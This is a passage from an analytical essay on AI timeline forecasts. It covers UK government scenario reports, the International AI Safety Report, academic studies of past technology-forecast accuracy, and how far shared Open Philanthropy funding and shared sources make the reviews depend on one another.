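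He worried about the opposite mistake among people who already work on AI risk. Some of them may be assuming an early date instead of just preparing for the possibility, and so neglecting work that takes years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or training students. For example, after publishing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, he had thought it was too late to write another. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. He acknowledged that AI safety work may do more good now, while fewer people are doing it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

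The 80% comes from Ord's own forecast, and other wide forecasts give different probabilities. Kokotajlo's median is four years away, so on his forecast the same book would more likely than not come too late.

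## Summaries by governments and international bodies

Official documents contain few dates from which a minister could pick a convenient one, as Ord feared some might. Most describe several ways AI might develop by 2030 and leave open when it will match people at most work. Two British papers from 2023 are partial exceptions that quote dates and probabilities from some of the same sources as the other reviews.

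### Two papers for the Bletchley summit

The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper, for the international AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The paper describes what the most capable general-purpose models could do at the time and what risks they might bring. Eight outside experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commented on it, but it does not represent their views or government policy. The government's announcement from the day after publication, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), lists intelligence assessments among the paper's sources.

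The short passage on timelines concerns highly autonomous AI that can do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Officials reported that several leading companies thought they might build such systems within the decade. They added that the median researcher in some surveys gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, and that some forecasts based on trends in computing costs and research effort gave the same result. But they also wrote that "many, if not most" other researchers did not expect AI to match people's general abilities within twenty years, and that earlier predictions of imminent breakthroughs had often failed.

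Officials cited only Karnofsky's 2021 overview for the trend forecasts. In that overview, biological anchors gave more than 10% by 2036 and semi-informative priors gave 8%, so "sometimes" is accurate. The claim about surveys is less accurate. Officials cited AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022 and the one by Zhang and colleagues. AI Impacts lists the years by which these surveys gave a 10% chance as 2025, 2029 and 2039, respectively. On those figures, the survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't support the claim, and the other two support a probability well above 10%.

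The passage also makes the two camps look further apart than they are. The 2022 survey's 50% date for human-level AI was 2060, so a typical respondent could give it more than a 10% chance by 2035 and still not expect it within twenty years. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how seriously to take a one-in-ten chance, and officials did not separate this from disagreement about the date.

The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts before writing *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), which accompanied the discussion paper. The office found that in surveys from 2011 to 2022, the date by which respondents thought human-level AI was 50% likely ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts it consulted gave dates for AGI from 2025 to 2070, and some did not think AGI was possible. Several who worked at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI might arrive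 within five to ten years. The office noted that these experts were not a representative sample, but thought their answers showed how uncertain experts were.

The range from 2040 to 2068 is the spread between the surveys' medians for different milestones, not the period in which AI will probably reach human level. The uncertainty within each survey is much wider. The 2068 date probably comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

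The office was warier of company forecasts in the annex than officials had been in the main paper. It noted that many experts who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it, and that companies need to keep investors interested. Independent experts usually can't examine the models. Todd's readers later made a similar complaint about company leaders.

### Why the office used scenarios

The office doubted the forecasts and also doubted that AGI was a useful thing to forecast. It thought numerical forecasting was limited because forecasters must make assumptions about the future, often come from a narrow pool of experts, and often overestimate or underestimate the speed of technological progress. They may also leave out regulation, public acceptance, or what several AI systems could do together. Surveys had small samples, unrepresentative respondents and inconsistent definitions.

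The office also argued that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, whether or not it matches people at most tasks. A system that is far better than people at some tasks but worse at others could be dangerous even though nobody would call it AGI. Experts would also probably disagree about whether a particular system qualified as AGI.

This is a good reason for a government to pay less attention to AGI, but a weaker reason to avoid forecasting dates. A forecaster could instead estimate when AI will gain a particular ability, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack without help. That ability would be easier to define, and the forecast would be more useful to the people preparing for it. The office listed abilities that would need to improve, including memory, planning and accuracy, but wrote that it was unclear which would develop or when.

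A horizon of 2030 fits the evidence better than one of several decades. In the discussion paper, officials expected rapid progress to continue for several years because spending was rising, chips and algorithms were improving, and a limit on one of them was unlikely to stop progress altogether. After 2030, keeping up the growth in computation and data would probably require new approaches, because developers might have to spend hundreds of billions of pounds on a single training run and find far more high-quality data than the internet readily offers.

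In a note to the paper, officials calculated that tripling spending on computation every year for seven years would raise it from the $50 million reportedly spent on GPT-4 to $150 billion. The correct result is about $109 billion, but the conclusion is the same. Current trends can support a forecast for a few years, but a median date in the 2050s depends on investment and discoveries that nobody can extrapolate. Officials did not give this as their reason for stopping at 2030.

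To build its scenarios, the office chose five factors that were important and uncertain: the ability of AI systems, who has access to them, their safety, how widely people use them, and international relations. It described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The staff eliminated those that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

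The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* describes five scenarios. In "AI disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches a service that it calls AGI shortly before 2030, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The office left out any new government intervention so that departments could use the scenarios to test their own policies. It also left out mostly benign futures. It acknowledged in the report that it had worked quickly to be ready for the summit and might have missed some evidence.

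Because the experts voted for variety, the number of scenarios in which something happens doesn't show how likely it is.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science kept the same method for *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it produced with the AI Security Institute and the UK's technology department. It made AI's effect on jobs a separate factor and grouped the five new scenarios by how fast AI improves.

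| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in some fields | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

The office did not estimate how likely any of these scenarios is, but comparing them with the 2023 set shows that its expectations changed substantially.

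AI progresses much faster in the office's new slowest scenario than in its 2023 equivalent. In the 2023 scenario, "AI disappoints", AI systems in 2030 still struggle with tasks that have several steps, and only a few users have put semi-autonomous agents to work. In Slow Burn, where progress slows after 2028, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, but it still has trouble with open-ended tasks and new ideas. According to the office, AI systems in 2026 already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields. They had therefore exceeded the abilities described in "AI disappoints" four years before its target date.

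The office's 2023 annex defined AGI as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. Only one of the 2023 scenarios has a system that clearly fits this definition, compared with three of the 2026 scenarios. In the Take-Off scenario, AI that automates AI research speeds up progress so much that from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These systems are well beyond AGI as defined in 2023, and the office attached no probability to the 2029 date.

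One source for the faster scenarios was METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The office reported that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. If that pace continued, models would reach tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, around the start of 2028.

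The office used METR's figures alongside other evidence and expert judgement rather than simply extrapolating them. It cautioned that METR's tasks have clear goals and easily checked answers, that a 50% success rate is only partial reliability, and that the figures don't show how fast businesses will adopt AI. Its fastest scenario is a little slower than the simple extrapolation but covers a much wider range of work.

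### The international report from one edition to the next

The countries at Bletchley agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and the UK government described its discussion paper as an initial step. The countries also commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For this edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, with Bengio as chair, and had full discretion over the content. They set out to bring together the scientific evidence and made no specific policy recommendations.

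The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim edition in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025. In both, the experts who wrote it disagreed about whether AI's abilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. Before the January edition appeared, OpenAI announced results for its reasoning model o3, and Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note explaining that they were much better than those of earlier models. In an October 2025 update, the experts attributed much of the recent progress to training models to solve problems step by step.

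According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI progress between 2026 and 2030 could slow down or level off, continue at its current pace, or speed up. Earlier editions described how fast AI might advance, whereas this one describes future progress relative to the current pace. Because that pace was already fast, the middle scenario implies a great deal of progress by 2030. Readers could easily miss this because every edition gives a range from slow to fast.

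*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four scenarios, from progress that stalls to progress that accelerates. It was published by the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, and draws on experts and on a set of indicators that the OECD is developing to compare AI with human abilities. The paper helps explain what would cause each path, which makes the scenarios more useful. A list of paths alone is almost impossible to get wrong, because progress can hardly do anything except slow down, continue or speed up. The OECD lists the paper as a contribution to the 2026 international report, but it does not represent the OECD's official view.

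The international report describes paths instead of giving a year, and governments can't be the whole reason, because they did not write it. The experts were asked to summarise the evidence, which includes forecasts of different milestones by people who disagree about whether some of those milestones will ever be reached. To give a median, the experts would have had to choose a milestone and decide whose forecasts to count, as Epoch's staff did. More than 100 authors would probably have found that harder to agree on than eight.

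### Should officials give a number?

There are strong reasons not to forecast a single year. Medians depend on choices that readers rarely see, such as the format of a survey question. People also tend to quote one number without its qualifications, as most articles that gave a date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey did. A government's date would carry more authority than a research group's, but it would rest on the same evidence.

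Scenarios can also be more useful than a date because a department can plan with them without anyone having to agree on when AGI will arrive. It can check whether a plan for retraining workers would work in each scenario, and which parts it would need to change. It can also work backwards from a future it wants to decide what to do first.

A department has to decide how much to spend preparing for each scenario. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only if something like the Take-Off scenario happens. The programme is worth the money if the chance of that is above 5%. Testing it against all five scenarios would show that it helps in one of them, but not whether that one is likely enough to justify the cost.

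The department will then have to estimate a probability itself, and the scenarios could lead it to a poor estimate. If officials treated all five as equally likely, they would give a 60% chance to AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In January 2023 Samotsvety, which expected AGI sooner than most of the groups in the earlier reviews, estimated a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, using a different definition. The office warned that the scenarios aren't predictions, but that warning doesn't give officials other weights to use.

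The Government Office for Science suggests that policymakers decide what to measure so they can tell which future is approaching. But in its slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028, and in its Take-Off scenario the leading systems outperform experts from 2029, so a department that waited for the scenarios to diverge could have only about a year to act.

The office mainly defends leaving out probabilities by arguing that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Its own revision casts doubt on the claim about data, since three years of new data were enough to make "AI disappoints" obsolete. Calculating probabilities doesn't remove uncertainty, but a probability would show readers how uncertain the forecaster is.

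The UK government's 2023 annex includes a scale that British intelligence analysts use to assign probability ranges to words, which lets officials give estimates without claiming much precision. On this scale "unlikely" means 25–35%, "a realistic possibility" means 40–50% and "almost certain" means 95–100%. The government used "almost certain" for its prediction that the most advanced models would become more capable over the next few years if developers still had the resources. For AGI, it wrote only that development was "not inevitable", which is compatible with almost any probability below 100%.

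The experts' views on AGI may have been too far apart for one phrase on the scale to cover. Officials could still have asked each expert for the probability of AGI by 2030 and by 2040 and published the spread of answers. They could do the same for the three rates of progress in the 2026 scenarios, which are more clearly defined than AGI. The figures would be rough, and some readers would misuse them, but departments would no longer have to guess which scenarios the experts take seriously.

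## Academic reviews of AI forecasting methods

The Government Office for Science chose scenarios over dates partly because it doubted that forecasts of technology decades ahead are any good. Scholars have tried to find out by reviewing how forecasters reach their dates and how often similar forecasts came true. They don't estimate an arrival date in these reviews, and some have recently questioned whether it is worth predicting when AGI will arrive at all.

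### Why experts might do badly

The earliest of these reviews is a chapter by Armstrong and Sotala, first published in 2012 in a volume from the University of West Bohemia in the Czech Republic. The publisher was academic, but the authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI, which both had close links to the effective altruism movement. They thanked both organisations for their support.

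Before looking at any data, Armstrong and Sotala asked whether experts answer this kind of question well. Psychologists have found that experts do best on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, where they can break the problem into parts and check their answers objectively. They do badly on unique tasks without feedback. Forecasting the arrival of AI has nearly all the bad features. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clear point in its favour, that people expect forecasters to make mistakes. Feedback matters most, and a researcher who says in 2012 that AI will arrive in 2045 gets none for decades.

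They thought forecasters could partly make up for this by building explicit models or making interim predictions that someone could check sooner. Few forecasters in their collection had done so, and some had relied only on their feelings.

Armstrong and Sotala also separated "grind", a lot of work of a known kind, from insight. Project managers can estimate grind reasonably well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely by a huge margin. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom guess when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach the power of the brain treats AI as grind. Armstrong and Sotala thought this was legitimate only if the forecaster had shown that no new insight was necessary, which many had not done. Cotra went further than those forecasters by estimating the computation needed for training,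 but her model still treats AI as grind.

Some models extrapolate a pattern without explaining what drives it. To test these, Armstrong and Sotala proposed imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores, and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. Hanson's history of growth phases did worse on this test. Someone who thinks the industrial revolution depended on Protestantism, and that Protestantism was a fluke due to Martin Luther, can't also believe that the timing of the industrial revolution was part of a regular pattern. Epoch's staff gave the phase transitions model, which rests on Hanson's history, 16% of the weight among their five models, and readers could use this test to help judge whether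 that was too much.

### What survives the spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala began with 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. If a prediction was for AI slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged, because the two kinds were about equally common.

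He and Sotala then compared 62 "experts" with 33 "non-experts" and found that 34% of the experts and 39% of the non-experts put AI 16 to 25 years away. Grace found that the labels actually recorded how each person had reached the prediction. Sotala later explained that, after a misunderstanding, his coding of the data was given a different meaning in the paper. He added that Grace could spot the mistake only because they had published their data.

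According to Grace, Armstrong and Sotala ended up roughly comparing predictions that relied on authority with predictions that gave other reasons, and the two groups looked alike. She didn't find this surprising, since whether a person mentions reasons on a given occasion seems fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives nearly the same date whether or not he talks about hardware. The result is still relevant to Armstrong and Sotala's hope of eventually sorting forecasting methods by reliability, because it gives no sign that forecasters who use different methods arrive at different dates.

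Even with correct labels, the groups of 62 and 33 were too small to settle the matter. The gap of five percentage points between them has a margin of error of about 20 points in each direction, so a large difference could easily have gone undetected. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by field, half of those by people who were neither researchers nor futurists put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8% of those by AGI researchers and 23% of those by other AI researchers. The groups therefore seem to differ, but this doesn't show which is more accurate.

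Armstrong and Sotala also distrusted experts because 15 predictions that had already failed had waiting times much like those in the rest. They suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. That is possible, but a prediction of "about 20 years" that was wrong in 1965 could be right in 2015, so similar waiting times don't show whether the newer predictions are wrong.

Like AI Impacts, they found little sign that forecasters tie the arrival of AI to their own lifetimes. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

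A follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), applied these tools to five well-known cases. Most are not about dates, including Dreyfus's criticism of early AI and the philosopher John Searle's argument that a program could behave intelligently without understanding anything.

### Checking old forecasts against what happened

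The only AGI forecasts that can be scored so far are those that have already failed. Forecasts of other technologies have been easier to check. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in a 1967 book as very likely before 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Those about computers and communication were about 80% correct, so those in the other eight fields must have been less than half correct on average.

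The largest studies came from the Tauri Group, an American consultancy later renamed Bryce. The US Department of Defense paid for them to get a baseline for comparing new forecasting methods, so they began well outside the effective altruism movement. The first covered about 300 forecasts. For the second, the 2012 study by Mullins that Muehlhauser had cited, analysts read 300 documents and extracted 2,279 forecasts, of which 2,092 were specific enough to assess. They were able to verify 1,055 of those, about half. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a random guess.

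Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) published the peer-reviewed account, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. New Space Economy treats it as a paper about the larger sample, but Mullins, a co-author, later wrote that it came from the first study. Of the nine attributes tested, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast looked affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall. Experts made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, but they were worse at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so the results don't support adjusting every forecast in one direction.

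If the same holds for AI, surveys of researchers are better evidence on whether machines will match people than on when they will. Trends should be better evidence on the timing, but only if the forecaster knows what level the trend has to reach. A forecaster extrapolating the power of satellites knows what "twice as powerful" means. Cotra's model uses two quantities, affordable and required computation, and only the first resembles the trends that did well in these studies.

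### The study that Open Philanthropy commissioned

Both studies were about technology, and many of their forecasts covered only a few years. Open Philanthropy wanted to know about longer periods and other subjects, so it commissioned a follow-up and chose the documents itself. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) took 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, including *Limits to Growth* and reports by NASA and the United Nations. Mullins and her colleagues verified 435 of them.

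A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 152 forecasts, or 35%, succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with eight or fewer forecasts each.

| Method | Successes | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
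|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 61 | 16% |

The experts' low score of 16% comes almost entirely from one group of experts in the 1960s, so it is weak evidence against surveys of AI researchers. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from a 1964 RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Some of the report's forecasts were odd. One was that the military would have a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

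All 37 forecasts from qualitative trends also came from one NASA document. The quantitative forecasts came mainly from three documents, whose forecasts succeeded 68%, 43% and 20% of the time. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table, so the choice of document may matter as much as the choice of method.

The success rate hardly changed with distance, at 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. Every forecast here looked at least ten years ahead, so this need not contradict the earlier finding that short forecasts do better. The rule also helps distant forecasts, since it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

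In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2061. Under the rule, that forecast would succeed if HLMI arrived between about 2048 and 2074. The median in the 2024 survey was 2042, which would succeed if HLMI arrived between about 2037 and 2047. The date has moved so much that at most one of the forecasts can succeed, although AI Impacts asked similar people about the same milestone. Because both dates are medians, a miss would not prove that either forecast was unreasonable.

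### How little the old forecasts can teach

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the 2018 study, found its results hard to learn from, partly because of vague wording and partly because its comparison with random guessing did not convince him. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess had a one in three chance of being right. It is less obvious what chance to assign a random guess when the forecast is that solar cells will reach 40% efficiency by 2005.

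Another reason was that forecasters almost never said how sure they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good record for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a poor one for someone who gave each 90%. Forecasters had also used different methods on different questions, so Muehlhauser could not tell whether a method was good or its questions were easy. In Mullins's sample, 41% of forecasts about population came true, compared with only 18% of those about the economy, and few of the economic forecasts used quantitative trends.

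One of Muehlhauser's examples of a vague forecast is a 1964 prediction that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. He asked whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count. It would be just as hard to decide what counts for many of the forecasts whose dates later reviews collected, which helps explain why Metaculus specifies four conditions for AGI.

The "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 results on political experts mostly looked only three to five years ahead. People who think long-range forecasting is hopeless often cite these results because the experts' accuracy fell towards chance, but Muehlhauser found that the fall was smaller than he had previously thought. The evidence therefore doesn't show that a 30-year forecast of AI must be worthless, though it also gives no good reason to trust one.

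### A survey paper as a review

Papers that report new surveys usually summarise the older ones, and reviewers may rely on these summaries without checking them. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys since 1972 that had asked about human-level AI. They found that the combined dates were all after 2030, mostly between 2035 and 2050, and that since 2016 they had moved later, mostly to between 2040 and 2070.

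The first lesson can't be right for all 19 surveys if the 1972 survey is Michie's, which had a median of 2022. The second matches AI Impacts' list, but it isn't clear that opinion changed, because surveys since 2016 have asked different people and some have used stricter definitions. Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the definitions varied, but don't estimate how much of the change this explains.

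Zhang and colleagues' paper is more useful on how to combine answers. AI Impacts averages everyone's probability for each year. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter of the respondents' gamma curves and used them to draw a single curve. This method is less sensitive to extreme answers, and they cited research in which it gave more accurate forecasts.

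However, the resulting curve may not match any individual's curve. A gamma curve's average wait is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three people's curves have shapes of 1, 2 and 5 and scales of 40, 60 and 5 years, giving average waits of 40, 120 and 25 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 40 years, so the combined curve has an average wait of 80 years, twice the median person's 40. In the real data, the two methods gave almost the same 50% date, though the medians produced a steeper curve.

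Zhang and colleagues found the same effect of question format as AI Impacts, with timelines 57% shorter in the fixed-probabilities format. In a model that also included the respondents' backgrounds, format was the only significant factor.

Another result suggests that researchers' forecasts for HLMI may not be very informative about AI. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034, but their date for HLMI barely moved. Perhaps they thought that writing a bestseller had little to do with the remaining obstacles to HLMI, or perhaps they had not thought about the two questions together.

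Several of the team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at FHI, and others at Syracuse University, the University of Pennsylvania, the Council on Foreign Relations and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Charlie Giattino, who calculated the dates for Roser's chart, was also an author.

### What forecasters should study

Giattino also worked with Ross Gruetzemacher and three others on *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (2021), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. They used the Delphi technique, which Muehlhauser had suggested for estimating when AI will arrive, to find out which questions and methods the field should prioritize.

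The highest priorities included how to check forecasts when only some of their dates have passed, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the available measures of AI performance are. The experts favoured using many methods. They thought statistical methods were more promising but saw value in adding human judgement, which is broadly in line with the studies of old technology forecasts.

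Checking partly resolved forecasts is probably the best available way to address the lack of feedback that Armstrong and Sotala described. Someone who gives dates for thirty milestones can start to learn once the first ten are resolved. Todd did this informally when he noticed that surveyed researchers had expected AI to write simple Python code years later than it did. But he had only one example, and a forecaster who is wrong about Python can still be right about AGI.

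### Whether to date AGI at all

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main learned society in the field, published a panel report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The question was about method, not timing, so the answers don't contradict the surveys that put HLMI in the 2040s. A researcher could think that larger models won't be enough and still expect someone to find the missing ideas by 2045. The answers are evidence against biological anchors and Epoch's Direct Approach, which assume that current methods will work with enough computation. The strength of that evidence is unclear because "current approaches" may or may not include the reasoning models that companies had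 just begun to release.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them are separate steps that take different amounts of time. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the paper. In a later essay they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability would bring sudden economic effects. On this view, even an accurate date for AGI would tell a government little about when to expect the consequences.

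This objection applies more to forecasts of AGI and HLMI than to forecasts of transformative AI. Karnofsky's rough definition of transformative AI requires the change to happen, so forecasters who use it already have to allow for slow adoption. The objection is also weakest where AI companies use AI themselves, because a laboratory can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Karnofsky had this route to rapid change in mind with PASTA. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research could advance so rapidly, because they expect progress to depend on slow feedback from real use. Someone who agrees with them has little reason to care about the AGI date, while someone who agrees with Karnofsky would care about when AI can do AI research, which few of the surveys have focused on.

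## How independent the reviews are of one another

Karnofsky's median date was 2060, half of the researchers in Roser's chart saw an even chance of human-level AI before 2061, and Epoch's average of forecasters' judgements reached 50% in 2045. These dates refer to different milestones. They also don't count as three independent findings, because many of the reviewers received money from the same foundation, helped with one another's work and reused the same few forecasts.

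### One foundation's money

Open Philanthropy staff wrote two of the reviews, and the foundation funded several of the organisations that produced the others. This table totals the grants the foundation had listed by 2025.

| Recipient | Grants | Total | Part in the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 6 | $1.5 million | Surveys of researchers and collections of predictions |
| Metaculus | 5 | $11.9 million | Forecasts that Epoch, Roser and Todd used |
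| Epoch AI | 4 | $13.2 million | The 2023 review |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 7 | At least $17.7 million | The 2022 tournament that supplied Todd's superforecasters |
| 80,000 Hours | 13 | $39.4 million | Todd's comparison |

Most of this money paid for other things. Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $10.6 million for marketing alone, and nearly all its grants to Metaculus were for developing the Metaculus website. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, studies forecasting in general. It received $6.3 million under Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* and another $10.1 million from Open Philanthropy (2025).

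Some grants came shortly before the work that reviewers relied on. Epoch received $1.96 million in June 2022, seven months before it published its review, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support* (2022). Metaculus received $5.5 million in May 2022, five months before Epoch recorded the Metaculus forecast. The grant was meant to provide better planning tools for Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others, according to *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022) by Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. AI Impacts received $345,000 for an expert survey in August 2023, according to Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). This was presumably the survey it ran that year, which had 2,778 respondents. Paying each of them $50 would have cost about $139,000.

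None of this shows that Open Philanthropy paid anyone to forecast a particular date. Nearly half of the grants were for general support, which isn't tied to any conclusion. Open Philanthropy first funded AI Impacts in 2016, with $32,000, after Muehlhauser had relied on its work, so in that case the foundation was paying for research it already found useful.

Money could still make the reviews more alike in two ways. First, a foundation that takes TAI seriously will mostly fund people who think its arrival date is worth studying, and people who think the question is meaningless are unlikely to apply. Second, Karnofsky's foundation used work it had funded as evidence. When he wrote to Tyler Cowen in 2022 that surveys and Metaculus forecasts supported the same conclusion as biological anchors, the foundation had already given money to both AI Impacts and Metaculus. The surveyed researchers and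 Metaculus users were free to disagree with him, but his foundation had helped decide which groups were asked.

### The same people

Cotra, Davidson, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser all worked at Open Philanthropy when they wrote the reports and reviews that others cite. Muehlhauser, who wrote the foundation's first review, later led its AI governance team. That team also handled forecasting grants until Open Philanthropy set up a separate team for them, so one of the earliest reviewers of timeline evidence came to oversee funding for more of it.

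Epoch's review has similar ties. Epoch AI thanked three people by name for their comments, and two of them had worked on forecasts in the review. Misha Yagudin belongs to Samotsvety, whose forecast received the most weight of any judgement-based forecast, and Zach Stein-Perlman had worked on AI Impacts' 2022 survey. They were well placed to notice if Epoch had misread their forecasts, but an outsider might have asked whether those forecasts belonged in the review.

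Several older sources have an author who worked at FHI, the research centre at Oxford. Armstrong worked there when he analysed past predictions, and Bostrom did when he surveyed experts with Müller. Sandberg, whose model of brain emulation Epoch included, also worked there.

The same person can also appear in different reviews in different roles. Amodei was one of the three friends whose views were Karnofsky's main evidence in 2016. By 2025 he was running Anthropic, and Todd's comparison included him among the company leaders. A reader who finds support for a real chance of early TAI in both reviews is therefore partly counting Amodei's views twice.

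### The same forecasts

The reviewers also drew on a short list of sources, which the table sets out for five of the reviews.

| Source | Karnofsky, 2021 | Epoch AI, 2023 | Roser, 2023 | UK discussion paper, 2023 | Todd, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | 2016 | 2022 | 2022 | 2016 and 2022 | 2023 |
| Cotra | Model | Model and personal forecast | Model and personal forecast | Through Karnofsky | – |
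| Semi-informative priors | Yes | Yes | – | Through Karnofsky | – |
| Metaculus | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Samotsvety | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |

All five reviews used an AI Impacts survey. The surveys were different but had the same central question and similar respondents, so a fault in the question would affect every column.

The British discussion paper shows how one source can be counted twice. Officials presented surveys and trend forecasts as separate support for a chance of more than 10% by 2035. But their only source for the trends was Karnofsky's overview, and his figure for 2036 already took account of AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which officials also cited directly.

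The same problem affects Epoch AI's average of judgements, since Cotra and Karnofsky both drew on biological anchors. Epoch AI therefore said that how much readers should update on Cotra's personal forecast depends on how much weight they already gave the biological anchors model and whether they had already accounted for the new evidence.

There is less evidence for the other judgements. Samotsvety's members had clearly read Open Philanthropy's reports, since they described moving away from methods such as semi-informative priors, but they didn't publish how much Cotra's model influenced them. Metaculus combines the forecasts of hundreds of users, and nobody knows how many had read her report or a summary of it. Many probably had, because her model was the best known in the field and the report was free to read.

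Some readers of Epoch's review complained of an echo chamber for this reason. One responded by giving much more weight to outside-view models such as Davidson's semi-informative priors. Davidson's calculation doesn't use Cotra's estimate of the computation that TAI requires, so this reduces the dependence on a single argument. It doesn't reduce the dependence on a single institution, because Open Philanthropy published Davidson's report too.

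Epoch's staff added a further link between the two averages when they chose the weights. Epoch AI noticed that people who trusted biological anchors tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast as well, so an opinion about a single report shaped both averages. Across the eight staff members, the two weights have a correlation of about 0.6, or about 0.3 without the one person who gave very high weights to both.

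### Leaving Open Philanthropy out

One way to measure this dependence is to remove Open Philanthropy's sources from Epoch's averages and see what happens to the chance of TAI by 2050. The foundation's two reports, biological anchors and semi-informative priors, carry 0.78 of the weight among the models. All eight staff members gave the pair more than half of their weight, from 57% to 92%. Without them, the other three models have to share the whole weight:

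[(0.03 × 8%) + (0.03 × 25%) + (0.16 × 8%)] / 0.22 ≈ 10%

The average of all five printed rows is about 29%, slightly above the 27% that Epoch published. Among the judgements, Cotra and Karnofsky carry 0.29 of the weight. Removing them and rescaling the rest gives odds of

(0.67^0.08 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.40)^(1/0.71) ≈ 1.43

or a probability of about 59%, compared with 57% when they are in.

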